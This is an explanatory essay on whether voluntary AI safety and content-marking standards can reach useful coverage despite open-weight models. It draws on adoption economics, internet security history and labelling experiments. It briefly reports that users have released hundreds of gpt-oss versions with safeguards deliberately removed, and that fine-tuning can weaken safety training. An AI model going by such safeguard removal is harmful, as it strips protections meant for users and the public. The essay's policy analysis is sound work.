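# Can voluntary AI safety standards reach useful coverage when open-weight models can defect?

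## The question and the terms it uses

Voluntary AI safety standards are rules for building, testing or labelling AI systems that companies follow without being legally required to. Many developers publish open-weight models that anyone can download, run on a home computer and change, and nobody can make all of those users follow the rules. The question is whether the standards can still cover enough AI systems to be useful.

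Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image generators, offers its models both ways. A customer can send a text prompt to the company's servers and get an image back. According to the company's August 2026 help page, *C2PA and Content Credentials in FLUX outputs*, every such image comes with a signed record of its origin. After the model generates an image, a signing service computes a hash of the pixels (a short string of characters that changes if the pixels change). The service then writes a record of the model's name and version and the time the image was created, signs it with the company's certificate, and stores it in the image file. It can also add an invisible watermark, which helps someone find the record if a website has stripped it from the file.

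Black Forest Labs also gives some models away. The smallest FLUX.2 model, released in January 2026, needs about 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, roughly what a decent gaming PC has. Images made with a downloaded copy are not signed, because the signing service runs on the company's own servers and the company does not let outsiders use its certificate. The instructions for the download, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2*, include an option to embed an invisible watermark and a recommendation to mark the metadata, but users can skip both.

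The European Commission lists this company as a signatory to the EU code of practice on marking AI content, along with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral.

### What "voluntary" means

A standard is voluntary if no law requires anyone to adopt it, though customers or regulators may reward those who do. One example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's name for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments to safety practices, which six American companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the commitments concern internal controls, audits and board oversight.

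Marking in the EU is a less clear-cut case, because many companies must mark AI-generated content but can choose whether to follow the code of practice for doing so. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to give the output a machine-readable mark. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Signing the code is optional, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, but a company that does not sign must show that it complies in some other way and may get more requests for information from the authorities. By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed the code, including 103 that signed the part on marking.

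That duty covers some uses of open-weight models but not others. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) read Article 50 as applying to finished systems such as apps and web tools, not to the underlying models. An open-source licence does not exempt a system, but end users have no duties. A business that builds an app on a downloaded model must therefore mark its output, while a hobbyist running the same model at home need not.

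The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) does little to close that gap. It only encourages model makers to build watermarking into the model itself. Most signatories must prohibit users from deliberately removing metadata marks, but for open-source releases a note in the documentation is enough.

### What open weights allow

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that it learns in training and that determine how it responds to an input. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) calls a model open-weight if anyone can download and freely modify its weights. The paper avoids the term "open source" because many developers publish the weights but keep the training data or code to themselves.

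Every request to a hosted model passes through the company's machines, so the company can refuse a prompt, filter an image, add a mark, ban a customer, or repair the model later. It can do none of this when a copy runs on someone else's computer. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) acknowledges that other people can run its models without the developer's oversight and modify them for purposes it forbids, and that the company cannot get all the copies back if a flaw turns up after release.

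People usually modify a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new examples. This costs very little compared with the original training. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but Özcan and colleagues think such terms are hard to enforce. They point to allegations that Chinese military users worked with Meta's models despite an explicit ban.

There are still good reasons to publish weights. In a separate opinion piece, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel mention startups, teachers and governments that would otherwise have no access to such tools, and independent researchers who can examine an open model directly. Anyone judging a standard that worked only by stopping open release would have to weigh the loss of those benefits against any harm it prevented.

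### Marking content and making models safe

Content-marking standards apply to outputs. The operator of a generator marks each image, recording or text with its origin, and a newspaper or social media platform can check for the mark later.

Model-safety standards cover testing before release, safeguards, and safety frameworks. In 2025, before publishing the weights, OpenAI tested its gpt-oss model by fine-tuning it to carry out malicious tasks under controlled conditions. It released the weights after concluding that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. Safeguards make a model or service refuse or block harmful requests. Black Forest Labs, for instance, filters pornographic material out of its training data, fine-tunes its models to suppress certain concepts, and runs further filters on its hosted services. Some companies also publish a safety framework,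 which states which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them.

Outsiders can check one sort of standard much more easily than the other. They can test whether a generator marks its images by making a few and examining them, as Rijsbosch and colleagues did with 50 generators. They cannot easily verify that a company followed its own safety framework, or that the framework worked, as Özcan and colleagues complain. Sometimes the standard itself is secret. Forlini (2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish its voluntary framework for vetting frontier models before release. External audits may help. The signatories of the White House accord are to hire auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

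A holdout is an actor or system to which a standard is not applied, whether through refusal, neglect or later removal. The damage a holdout does also differs. An unmarked image is one more image of unknown origin, whereas the owner of a capable model without safeguards can use it as often as they like for things its developer would have blocked.

### The older standards and the newer marks

HTTPS is the encrypted form of HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages. The website presents a certificate from an organisation the browser trusts, confirming that the site controls its domain name. The browser checks the certificate and sets up an encrypted connection, so nobody in between can read or alter the page.

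The original design of email lets a sender put any address in the "From" line, and email authentication was added to fix this. Two standards, SPF and DKIM, let the receiving server check whether a message really comes from the domain in that address. A third, DMARC, lets the domain's owner tell receivers to reject mail that fails the check, to treat it as suspicious or, under the policy p=none, to do nothing.

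Signed metadata is the record that Black Forest Labs puts into its hosted images. The usual format is Content Credentials, an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Software can use the signature to check who made the record and whether anyone has changed the file since. The signature relies on the same kind of certificate as HTTPS, but with a separate list of trusted issuers (C2PA, 2025). The coalition stresses that a valid credential does not mean the content is true.

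A watermark is a faint pattern in pixels, sound or word choice that people do not notice but a matching detector can find. OpenAI adds signed metadata and a watermark called SynthID, which Google developed, to images that people make with ChatGPT. It uses both because, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), metadata holds more detail but is easily lost, for example in a screenshot, while a watermark holds less but tends to last longer.

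If a detector finds neither, the image may come from a camera, from a generator that does not mark its images, or from one that does but whose mark has since disappeared. Under a policy of default deny, a platform could still treat everything without a valid mark as suspect, and warn about it, demote it or refuse it.

An HTTPS certificate is a credential, which a site's owner wants because browsers treat the site better. An "AI-generated" mark is a disclosure label, and whoever uses it may lose trust or reach. This difference matters a great deal for adoption. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that providers often want to offer customers images with no visible or invisible sign of artificial origin. The C2PA format can serve as either a credential or a disclosure label. A news agency may sign a photograph to show that it came from a camera, while an image generator signs a picture to disclose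 that AI made it.

### Four kinds of defection

Coverage is the share of a stated total (developers, models, images, page views) to which a standard is actually applied. Useful coverage is the level at which the standard achieves its purpose, which may be well under 100% or the full 100%. "Defection" can mean four things, and a coverage figure does not reflect all of them.

The simplest form of defection is never adopting the standard. Rijsbosch and colleagues found adequate machine-readable marking in only 38% of the generators they tested, in results published in March 2025, before the EU duty applied. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* pointed out that many tools have little incentive to do better. On model safety, Özcan and colleagues write that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models about as capable as gpt-oss within weeks of it, without presenting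 comparable evaluations. This kind of defection at least lowers the measured coverage, as long as whoever is counting knows the holdout exists.

A company can also adopt a standard on paper and not comply. The 103 signatures on the marking part of the EU code are promises, and their number doesn't show how many images carry a mark. It can also be hard to tell whether a company has broken its promise. Özcan and colleagues report that Meta released the weights of its most advanced models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. But that framework contained no commitment to publish one, so Meta may have complied with it fully.

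In other cases the developer complies, but users remove the safeguards or markings. OpenAI tested gpt-oss before release, and hundreds of versions with the safeguards deliberately removed have appeared since. Users can also weaken a model's safety training without noticing when they fine-tune it for an innocent purpose. Avoiding marking takes even less effort, since a user who downloads FLUX.2 can leave the watermark off. A count of compliant developers would include all of these cases as successes.

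The remaining kind is bad-faith adoption, in which someone meets a standard in order to look trustworthy. A phishing site can have a valid HTTPS certificate, because the certificate shows that the owner controls the domain name, not that the owner is honest. Similarly, a propagandist could sign a staged photograph, or a developer could publish an impressive safety framework mainly to keep regulators away. Bad-faith adoption raises the coverage figure while making it less informative.

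### The argument under test

The hopeful case for voluntary AI standards leans on the history of the internet, and in particular on the role of gatekeepers. A gatekeeper is a company or body through which much traffic, content or software passes and which can penalise whatever does not meet a standard, as a browser maker can with websites or a large mailbox provider with email. Set out in steps, the argument is this:

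1. Voluntary internet security standards reached high coverage after long stagnation.
2. Pressure from a few gatekeepers did the decisive work.
3. AI content and AI models pass through comparable gatekeepers, which have a reason to apply pressure.
4. Incomplete coverage is still useful.

Therefore voluntary AI standards can succeed despite open-weight holdouts.

Premises 1 and 2 are claims about the past. Premise 3 draws the analogy, and if it is false, the first two could be true but irrelevant to AI. Premise 4 is about the holdouts that remain after the gatekeepers have done what they can. It combines two claims, one about marking and one about model safety, and either could be true without the other.

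"Why voluntary adoption stalls and what outside pressure changes" examines the mechanism behind premise 2. Two histories, "How HTTPS came to cover almost all web browsing" and "Why email authentication spread widely but is often not enforced", then test premises 1 and 2 together. "Which companies could penalise holdouts, and whether they would" addresses premise 3.

Premise 4 needs a longer discussion. "What counts as useful coverage" explains what would make the premise true, and "How much AI-generated content carries a mark today" gives current figures. "What happens to marking when anyone can run and change the model" tests the premise for marking, and "Whether safety standards for the models themselves can tolerate holdouts" tests it for model safety. "What the evidence supports" discusses the argument's conclusion.

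## What counts as useful coverage

To test premise 4, that incomplete coverage is still useful, we first need to know what the coverage figure is a percentage of. How much damage the uncovered part can do also matters, and this varies a lot between problems.

### Ninety per cent of what?

Suppose that ten companies make image generators and nine of them adopt a marking standard. Each of the nine runs one hosted service. The tenth publishes its model's weights, and other people turn these into 90 apps and modified versions, none of which marks anything. The nine services are far more popular than everything else, so they produce 95 of every 100 AI images. Some social media sites strip the marks from uploaded files, and when somebody looks at an AI image, it still carries a mark only 60 times in 100. Finally, people who want to pass off a fake as a real photograph mostly avoid the nine services,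 so only 20 of every 100 deceptive AI images carry a mark. The numbers are invented, but here is the coverage of this one standard:

| Total | Covered part | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 9 of 10 companies | 90% |
| Systems | 9 of 100 generators | 9% |
| Outputs | 95 of every 100 AI images | 95% |
| Views | 60 of every 100 views of an AI image | 60% |
| Harmful cases | 20 of every 100 deceptive AI images | 20% |

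All five figures are correct, but they suit different purposes. A researcher who wants to keep AI images out of a dataset should look at outputs, and a platform that wants its users to know which images are AI-generated should look at views. Anyone worried about faked photographs of politicians should look at the last row, where the standard has mostly failed.

The 95% and the 20% differ so much because people choose their tools. Someone faking a news photograph has far more reason to avoid a tool that marks its files than someone making a birthday card. WITNESS, a human rights organisation, made this point in its comments on the second draft of the EU's code of practice. The informal users of open weights, who have no marking duty, include people who spread disinformation on purpose.

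The most relevant total is often the hardest to count. We can count developers from a list of signatures, but nobody has a list of all deceptive images, and any such list would miss the fakes that fooled everyone. Model-safety standards have the same difficulty. If we knew that nine out of ten developers test their models, we would still know little about how many dangerous requests meet a working safeguard, because a user refused by one model can try another.

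### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

Economists have studied a similar problem with public goods, such as flood defences, which protect people whether or not they helped to build them. The usual assumption was that the amount of protection is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*, pointed out that it can also depend on the smallest contribution or on the largest. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), applied the idea to computer systems. Varian writes the efforts of two people as x₁ and x₂, and the probability that the system works as P(F), which goes up as F goes up. The three cases differ only in F, and a city under attack illustrates each of them:

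- Total effort: F = x₁ + x₂. The city has one wall, and its strength depends on the builders' combined work.
- Weakest link: F = min(x₁, x₂). The wall varies in height, and the attackers climb over at the lowest point.
- Best shot: F = max(x₁, x₂). The city has several walls, and only the highest one matters.

These cases react very differently to a growing number of people. If effort costs some people more than others, Varian shows, a total-effort system becomes more reliable as more people join, but a weakest-link system becomes less reliable, because the newcomers may include someone who does even less than the worst of the existing members. (If everyone is identical, adding people makes no difference to a weakest-link system.)

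Suppose a thousand farmers each look after a stretch of the same dyke, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of neglecting it. On average, 99.9% of them do their job, but the chance that all of them do, and the land stays dry, is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. With five thousand farmers, it is under 1%. Where a single failure is enough to cause harm, each additional download of an open-weight model lowers the chance of avoiding it in the same way.

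Varian also considers an attacker who puts effort into making the system fail. If protection costs the defender little relative to what is at stake, and attacking costs a lot relative to what the attacker could gain, the attacker gives up. The defender then only has to do enough to deter the attacker. So coverage well below 100% can be useful against people who attack for profit, provided that it makes attacking unprofitable.

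Defense against spam is a good example of total effort. A spammer sends millions of messages and makes money from a few replies, so each mailbox that filters them and each domain that becomes harder to forge reduces the spammer's income. But a criminal who wants one finance clerk to pay one forged invoice needs only one message to get through, so for the clerk's employer, email security is closer to a weakest-link problem.

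Encrypted browsing is mostly additive too. Each encrypted visit protects that visitor, and a bank's customers are no less safe because a cooking blog doesn't encrypt its pages. But an unencrypted page can weaken the protection of other pages on the same site. If it links to an encrypted login page, an attacker on the network can change the link.

Preventing catastrophic misuse of AI looks like the clearest weakest-link case, since a single successful attack would be a catastrophe. This assumes that the attacker lacks only a capable model without safeguards, which "Whether safety standards for the models themselves can tolerate holdouts" examines. Everyday misuse such as fraud is closer to spam, so even model-safety standards do not all belong in one category.

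Content labelling is harder to classify because the category depends on what the labels are for. For a researcher cleaning up a dataset, labelling is a total-effort problem, since every mark helps and a few gaps do little harm. Preventing deception before an election is a weakest-link problem, since one convincing unmarked fake the night before the vote may do damage however many other images are marked. Exposing that fake is partly a best-shot problem, since one newsroom can find the original photograph for all the others.

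In all three of Varian's cases, extra effort may be wasted but never makes protection worse. Labeling more images could make it worse, because marking some images changes what people can infer from the unmarked ones.

### What a viewer can infer from a missing mark

Let *a* be the share of all images that AI made, *c* the share of AI images that still carry a mark when someone sees them, and *h* the share of authentic images that carry a signature, for example from a camera or a news agency. An image without any mark is either an AI image that has none, and these make up a(1 − c) of all images, or an authentic image that nobody signed, and these make up (1 − a)(1 − h). The probability that an unmarked image came from AI is therefore:

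P(AI | no mark) = a(1 − c) / [a(1 − c) + (1 − a)(1 − h)]

If half of 1,000 images are AI-generated and 90% of those carry a mark, 50 AI images are unmarked. If nobody signs authentic images, the probability that an image with neither a mark nor a signature is AI-generated is 50/550, or 9%. If 95% of authentic images are signed, only 25 are unsigned, and the probability rises to 50/75, or 67%. Signing authentic images therefore turns a missing mark from evidence that an image is authentic into evidence that it is AI-generated, even though AI companies mark the same share of their images in both cases.

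Other combinations, still with half the images coming from AI:

| AI images with a mark (c) | Authentic images with a signature (h) | Chance that an unmarked image is from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 90% | 0% | 9% |
| 99% | 0% | 1% |
| 90% | 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 90% | 95% | 67% |
| 0% | 95% | 95% |

When both rates are 90%, as in one row of the table, a missing mark isn't evidence either way. Whatever the mixture of AI and authentic images, a missing mark is evidence that an image came from AI only if *h* is greater than *c*, meaning that honest photographers sign more reliably than AI companies mark. If only the AI companies take part, the remaining unmarked fakes become more believable as marking improves. At 99% coverage, a viewer would be right to think an unmarked image is almost certainly authentic.

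(The last row does not mean that marking AI images is a mistake. Without it, all 500 AI images would be in the unmarked pile instead of 50.)

Default deny, the policy of treating everything without a valid mark as suspect, depends heavily on these numbers. If no authentic images were signed, a platform that blocked every unmarked image would block 500 authentic ones to catch 50 from AI. If 95% were signed, it would block 25 to catch the same 50, which some platforms might accept. But if AI made only a tenth of the images, the platform would block 45 authentic images for every 10 from AI at the same rates. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) expect that some legitimate images will never have secure records of their origin, and ask the industry to find ways of displaying the records that don't discredit such images.

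A viewer who sees no mark on an image can also be right that it probably didn't come from AI but wrong to think it is less likely to be a deceptive AI image. Suppose there are 100,000 images, with *c* at 90% and *h* at zero, and 500 of the 50,000 AI images are deceptive. As in the invented example above, only 20% of the deceptive ones carry a mark, so 400 of them are among the 55,000 unmarked images. If an image has no mark, the chance that it came from AI falls from 50% to 9%, but the chance that it is a deceptive AI image rises slightly, from 0.5% to 0.7%.

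The formula simplifies by assuming that nobody forges a mark and that every image is either from AI or authentic. In *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, Germani and Spitale (2026) give the example of an artist who prints a first idea from an image generator and paints over it by hand. A durable watermark could lead to an "AI-generated" label for the whole painting, while a fragile one would disappear and leave no trace of the AI's part.

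### Credentials and disclosure labels

In the formula, *h* measures the use of credentials, which photographers and newspapers have a reason to want, and *c* measures the use of disclosure labels, which can reduce trust in those who use them.

In much of the research, people think less of something once they learn that AI made it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reviews this work, including 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing AI use reduced trust, whether or not people already suspected it. In another study, 565 people rated identical paintings lower on qualities including beauty and meaning when they were described as "AI-generated" instead of "human-created". *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a survey experiment on a probability sample of UK adults, also found that the label made an article seem less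 accurate, though it had few wider effects.

Disclosing AI use doesn't always bring this penalty. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,601 Americans, some of whom were told that AI had written a message. Most of those who saw an authorship label believed it, but it did not change how persuasive or accurate they found the message, or whether they would share it. The Debrief reported in 2026 on a smaller experiment, with just over 400 people, in which AI labels made false science posts more credible and correct ones less credible. The effect of labels therefore varies, and the damage to a user's reputation probably depends on the setting. An advertiser whose customers dislike AI pictures would still take a risk by disclosing them.

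Honest publishers also face a penalty when readers mistake real photographs for AI images. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 UK adults the same news article with either a real wire-service photograph or a similar AI image. Many thought even the real photograph was synthetic. Those readers were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter and rated its quality lower by a similar amount, though some may already have distrusted the outlet. This gives newspapers a motive to sign their photographs, but it doesn't show that signing would work, because labels did little to correct readers' mistakes about where the picture came from.

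People may also become more suspicious when they know they are looking at a mix of human and AI content. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which participants read Airbnb profiles written by humans. Attributing a profile to AI reduced trust in it only when participants believed the set contained both human-written and AI-written profiles. Social media feeds also mix human and AI content.

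According to Young and colleagues, a Microsoft team first developed the C2PA format as a credential for news reports and other authentic media, and disclosure of AI content was added later. Someone trying to cheat wants to forge a credential, but usually wants to remove a disclosure label. An exception is what Young and colleagues call a reversal attack, in which someone tries to discredit a genuine photograph by making it look AI-generated.

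Forgery makes a high *h* harder to reach. Cameras often work offline, so they have to sign photographs themselves, and their owners may be able to tamper with them. Young and colleagues conclude that an ordinary offline camera cannot provide high-confidence records without built-in secure hardware. If cheap cameras sign anything their owners give them, the signing rate rises, but fakes get signed too.

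The two kinds of mark also have opposite effects on holdouts. If only AI images carry marks, a person running an open-weight model at home benefits from leaving the mark off, because ordinary photographs are unmarked too. Under default deny, with nearly all honest content signed, the same unmarked image would attract suspicion. A voluntary standard could then put some pressure on people who never agreed to it, but only after a great many honest people had adopted it.

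### Do people trust unlabelled content more?

Real viewers don't know *a*, *c* or *h*, and may not reason this way. The first evidence came from research on fact-checking. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) began with a Bayesian model much like the formula above. In this model, if people think an untagged headline may have passed a check, warnings on some false headlines should make all the untagged ones more believable.

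In their first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated 12 true and 12 false headlines. One group saw no tags, and the other saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the perceived accuracy of false headlines was 0.220 without tags in the first group. In the second group, it was 0.187 for tagged false headlines but 0.229 for untagged ones. This increase was about a third the size of the decrease the tags were meant to cause. The researchers asked some participants about the untagged headlines, and 21.5% said fact-checkers had verified them.

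In the second experiment, researchers asked 1,568 people which headlines they would share. One group saw no stamps and said they would share 29.8% of the false headlines. Another group saw a red "FALSE" stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines, after the researchers explained that unstamped headlines were either unchecked or true. That group said they would share 16.1% of the stamped headlines and 36.2% of the unstamped false ones.

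They had some reason for this. If we put the experiment's numbers into the formula, with "false" in place of "AI", we find that only 20% of unstamped headlines were false, compared with 50% of the whole set. The four unstamped false headlines gained credibility because most of the other unstamped headlines were true.

A third group also saw "TRUE" stamps on three-quarters of the true headlines. This is equivalent to setting *h* equal to *c*, where a missing stamp carries no information under the formula. The side effect disappeared, and people in this group were slightly less willing to share unstamped headlines than people who saw no stamps at all. Adding credentials removed the false reassurance, at least for headlines and when a trusted fact-checker handed out both kinds of stamp.

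The result might not carry over to "AI-generated" labels, because they don't indicate whether content is true. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested this in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026) with 877 German Instagram users, who judged whether the events in six authentic photographs and six AI images had really happened. Some participants saw labels on three of the AI images. The labels lowered the perceived authenticity of those images by about 0.27 standard deviations, while that of unlabelled images rose by 0.057, about a fifth as much.

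A closer look makes this less alarming. The gain was statistically significant for authentic photographs, which deserved it, but smaller and not significant for unlabelled AI images. The experiment was too small to establish that the two really differ. It also appears that people infer much less from a missing label than the formula would allow. With half the AI images labelled, an ideal reasoner who knew the rates would have lowered the chance that an unlabelled image was from AI from 50% to 33%. The average rating moved by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. (Participants had to guess the rates, and the question was about events rather than images, so the comparison is rough.)

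*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two much larger experiments on political news posts, with 11,044 respondents in all. Again, labelling only some of the content made the unlabelled content seem more authentic. The labels also made people less willing to believe or share posts whose claims were true.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the US and the EU to judge true and false claims shown with AI or human-made images. Labels on AI images helped participants recognise slightly more of the false claims shown with those images (84.9%, against 82.1% without labels). But people who saw labels also believed more of the false claims with human-made images and doubted more of the true claims with AI images. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false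 ones than people who saw no labels.

One group in this experiment saw a label on every AI image and on nothing else. Even this 100% coverage of outputs could not help against a real photograph with a false caption. Full coverage is enough if the standard is meant to identify where images come from, but it may achieve little if the standard is meant to stop people being fooled. For that purpose, marking has to be judged against a total that includes deceptive images from ordinary cameras.

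Not every experiment finds a side effect. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that Altay and Gilardi's earlier study of AI labels on headlines found no spillover to unlabelled headlines. Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), in *It Works When It Works*, found almost no overall effect on unlabelled AI images, and they think two reactions cancelled out. Seeing labels on some images made the others seem more authentic, but it also reminded people that AI images were around and made them more sceptical in general.

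Partial labelling probably makes people slightly more likely to believe unlabelled content, but the evidence is weakest for unlabelled AI fakes, the images that matter most. Pawelczyk and colleagues warn against dismissing the effect because it is small, since platforms are unlikely to label everything and a slight increase in belief could add up over a very large audience. They suggest repeating the test with "Human-made" or "Verified" labels on the authentic photographs, to see whether credentials can cancel the effect for images as they did for headlines.

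## Why voluntary adoption stalls and what outside pressure changes

A missing signature on a photograph is informative only once most honest photographers sign. The first to sign has to buy a new camera or software right away and gets little in return, because readers are not yet looking for signatures. Most of the later benefit goes to readers and other photographers. If every photographer reasons this way, nobody signs, even if they would all prefer that everyone did.

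Huston (2019), of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, calls a problem economically hard if the people who pay for the solution are not the ones who benefit from it. Internet engineers have often faced such problems. The same talk describes the move to IPv6, a newer internet addressing system, as "a protracted exercise in industry-wide indecision".

### Why nobody wants to go first

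Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, worked out why useful security standards get stuck. In their model, each user *i* pays a fixed cost cᵢ to adopt a standard and gets a benefit bᵢ(A), which depends on the set A of users who have adopted it. Society gains if the benefits add up to more than the costs:

Σ(bᵢ(A) − cᵢ) > 0

Users can wait, and each one adopts only when the benefit at that moment exceeds the cost. Adoption therefore requires an order in which the first user gains from adopting alone, the second gains from joining the first, and so on. If nobody gains from going first, adoption never starts. Ozment and Schechter call this the bootstrapping problem.

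Some users may also lose by adopting even when society as a whole gains. The winners could in theory compensate them, but this is difficult when many winners each gain only a little.

Standards that prove who sent something have an extra difficulty, because recipients must decide what to do with anything that lacks proof. Suppose Bob gets an unsigned email that appears to come from Alice. He should reject it as a forgery if she signs all her email and accept it if she never signs, but he doesn't know which she does. Signatures give him very little protection if he accepts all unsigned email, but rejecting it all would cut him off from everyone who hasn't adopted the standard. While few people sign, losing that contact is worse for him than going without the protection.

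Ozment and Schechter's solution is a secure directory in which senders can announce that they sign everything. Recipients can then reject unsigned messages from those senders and accept the rest. A newspaper could similarly announce that it signs all its photographs, so that readers would distrust an unsigned one with its name on it. But an anonymous picture on social media has no named source to look up.

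### A small model of outside pressure

A simpler model shows what a gatekeeper can change. Let *n* be the share of actors who have adopted a standard, *v* the benefit each would get if everybody adopted it, and *p* the penalty that a gatekeeper imposes on those who don't. An actor adopts if v·n + p is at least as large as its own cost. Costs range evenly from 0 to 1, so 30% of actors have a cost of 0.3 or less, 40% have a cost of 0.4 or less, and so on. Adoption stops changing when the share of actors whose costs are low enough equals the share who have already adopted:

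n = v·n + p, which gives n = p/(1 − v)

(If the formula gives more than 1, everybody adopts.)

With no penalty, nobody adopts, even if *v* is 0.9 and universal adoption would give each actor a benefit of 0.9 at an average cost of 0.5.

Now let *v* be 0.5 and *p* be 0.1. The 10% of actors with the lowest costs adopt to escape the penalty. This makes adoption worth 0.05 more to everyone else, which brings in another 5%, then another 2.5%, until adoption levels off at 20%. If the gatekeeper raises the penalty to 0.4, adoption reaches 80%. The penalty alone accounts for half of those adopters, and the other half follow because others have adopted. (At this value of *v*, the adopters' benefits add up to exactly what they pay. The pressure is worthwhile only if other people, such as readers, benefit too.)

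If the gatekeeper's penalty can't reach a quarter of the actors, and their costs vary as much as everyone else's, the equation becomes n = v·n + 0.75p and adoption falls from 80% to 60%. Adoption also falls among the actors the penalty can reach, to 70%, because adopting is worth less to them when fewer others do it. Of the actors it can't reach, 30% still adopt for the benefit alone.

Actors beyond reach are unlikely to be so typical. If they are the quarter with the highest costs, perhaps because they make a living from deception, overall adoption falls only to 75%, because everyone except them adopts. Coverage is higher than in the previous example, even though the standard misses all of the actors most likely to cause harm.

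Another assumption in the model is that adoption by others makes a standard more attractive. Ozment and Schechter similarly assume that the benefit to an adopter never falls as more people join. Such an assumption is reasonable for encryption but doubtful for disclosure labels. The more AI images carry a label, the more someone passing off a fake gains by leaving it off. In that case *v* would be negative. With *v* at −0.5 and the penalty at 0.4, adoption is 27%, below the 40% that the penalty would achieve if nobody cared what others did.

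### Critical mass

In these examples, a slightly larger penalty always produces slightly more adoption because the actors' costs vary widely. The result is very different if most actors face similar costs. The last column of this table shows what happens if costs are spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.6, with the average still 0.5. Nobody has adopted at the start, and *v* is 0.5 throughout.

| Penalty (p) | Adoption if costs range from 0 to 1 | Adoption if costs range from 0.4 to 0.6 |
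|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 0% |
| 0.39 | 78% | 0% |
| 0.41 | 82% | 100% |

A penalty of 0.39 is too small to make even the actor with the lowest cost adopt. At 0.41, a few actors adopt, which makes adoption worthwhile for a larger group, and soon all of them have adopted. A gatekeeper that raised the penalty gradually would see no result for a long time and might give up just before it worked.

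Agreement among the actors can replace some of this pressure. At a penalty of 0.3, no actor would adopt alone, but if slightly more than a third adopted together, the rest would follow. At a penalty of 0.2, this critical mass would be two-thirds.

Once everybody has adopted, the gatekeeper can also cut the penalty to 0.1 without losing any adopters. If costs range from 0 to 1, the same cut would bring adoption back down to 20%. So temporary pressure can have a permanent effect, but only if adoption has passed a critical mass and the benefit from other adopters is large enough to keep it there.

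*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives the classic account of such jumps. A person's threshold is the share of other people who must act before that person does. In the model above, an actor with cost *c* has a threshold of (c − p)/v, so a penalty lowers everybody's threshold. Granovetter imagines a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, nobody joins the person who broke the window, although the two crowds are almost identical.

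In another example, the thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. About six people riot at most until the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2, when the number jumps to nearly 100. Granovetter concludes that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what the group does. If almost nobody uses a safety standard, this doesn't show that developers dislike it or that widespread adoption is far off.

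Real groups are probably less fragile than Granovetter's crowd. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior makes the outcome less sensitive to small differences between groups, and so more predictable. A standard is therefore unlikely to fail because a single company didn't join. But equal pressure can still produce very different results in groups with the same average costs.

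### Five levers

Ozment and Schechter compare six remedies for the bootstrapping problem. A government can require everyone to adopt the standard, or only some people. Designers can bundle it with something else that users want, or make it useful within a single organisation. Groups can agree to adopt together, and somebody can subsidise the cost. Where there are holdouts, we also need to know whom each kind of pressure can reach, so it helps to distinguish five kinds: lower costs, bundled benefits, ranking rewards, warnings or refusals, and law.

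Lower adoption costs can benefit everybody, including people whom no gatekeeper can penalise. In the model, cutting every actor's cost by 0.4 has the same effect as a penalty of 0.4 that nobody can escape. Clayton (2013), in *Overview of Economic Models*, gives the example of DNSSEC, a standard for signing the directory records that turn domain names into internet addresses. The registry for Sweden's .se domains charged less for names that used DNSSEC, and adoption jumped overnight. Discounts don't remove non-financial obstacles, though, such as an advertiser's fear that customers will dislike an "AI-generated" label.

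Bundled benefits give adopters something useful before others join. SSH, which system administrators use to control remote computers securely, spread easily. It worked much like the insecure commands it replaced, and an organisation got nearly the full benefit as soon as its own staff and servers switched. Companies similarly bought their first fax machines to connect their own offices. But adoption within organisations doesn't always spread further. Ozment and Schechter note that many organisations used IPsec, another encryption standard, for private connections to their own networks, with little effect on its adoption elsewhere.

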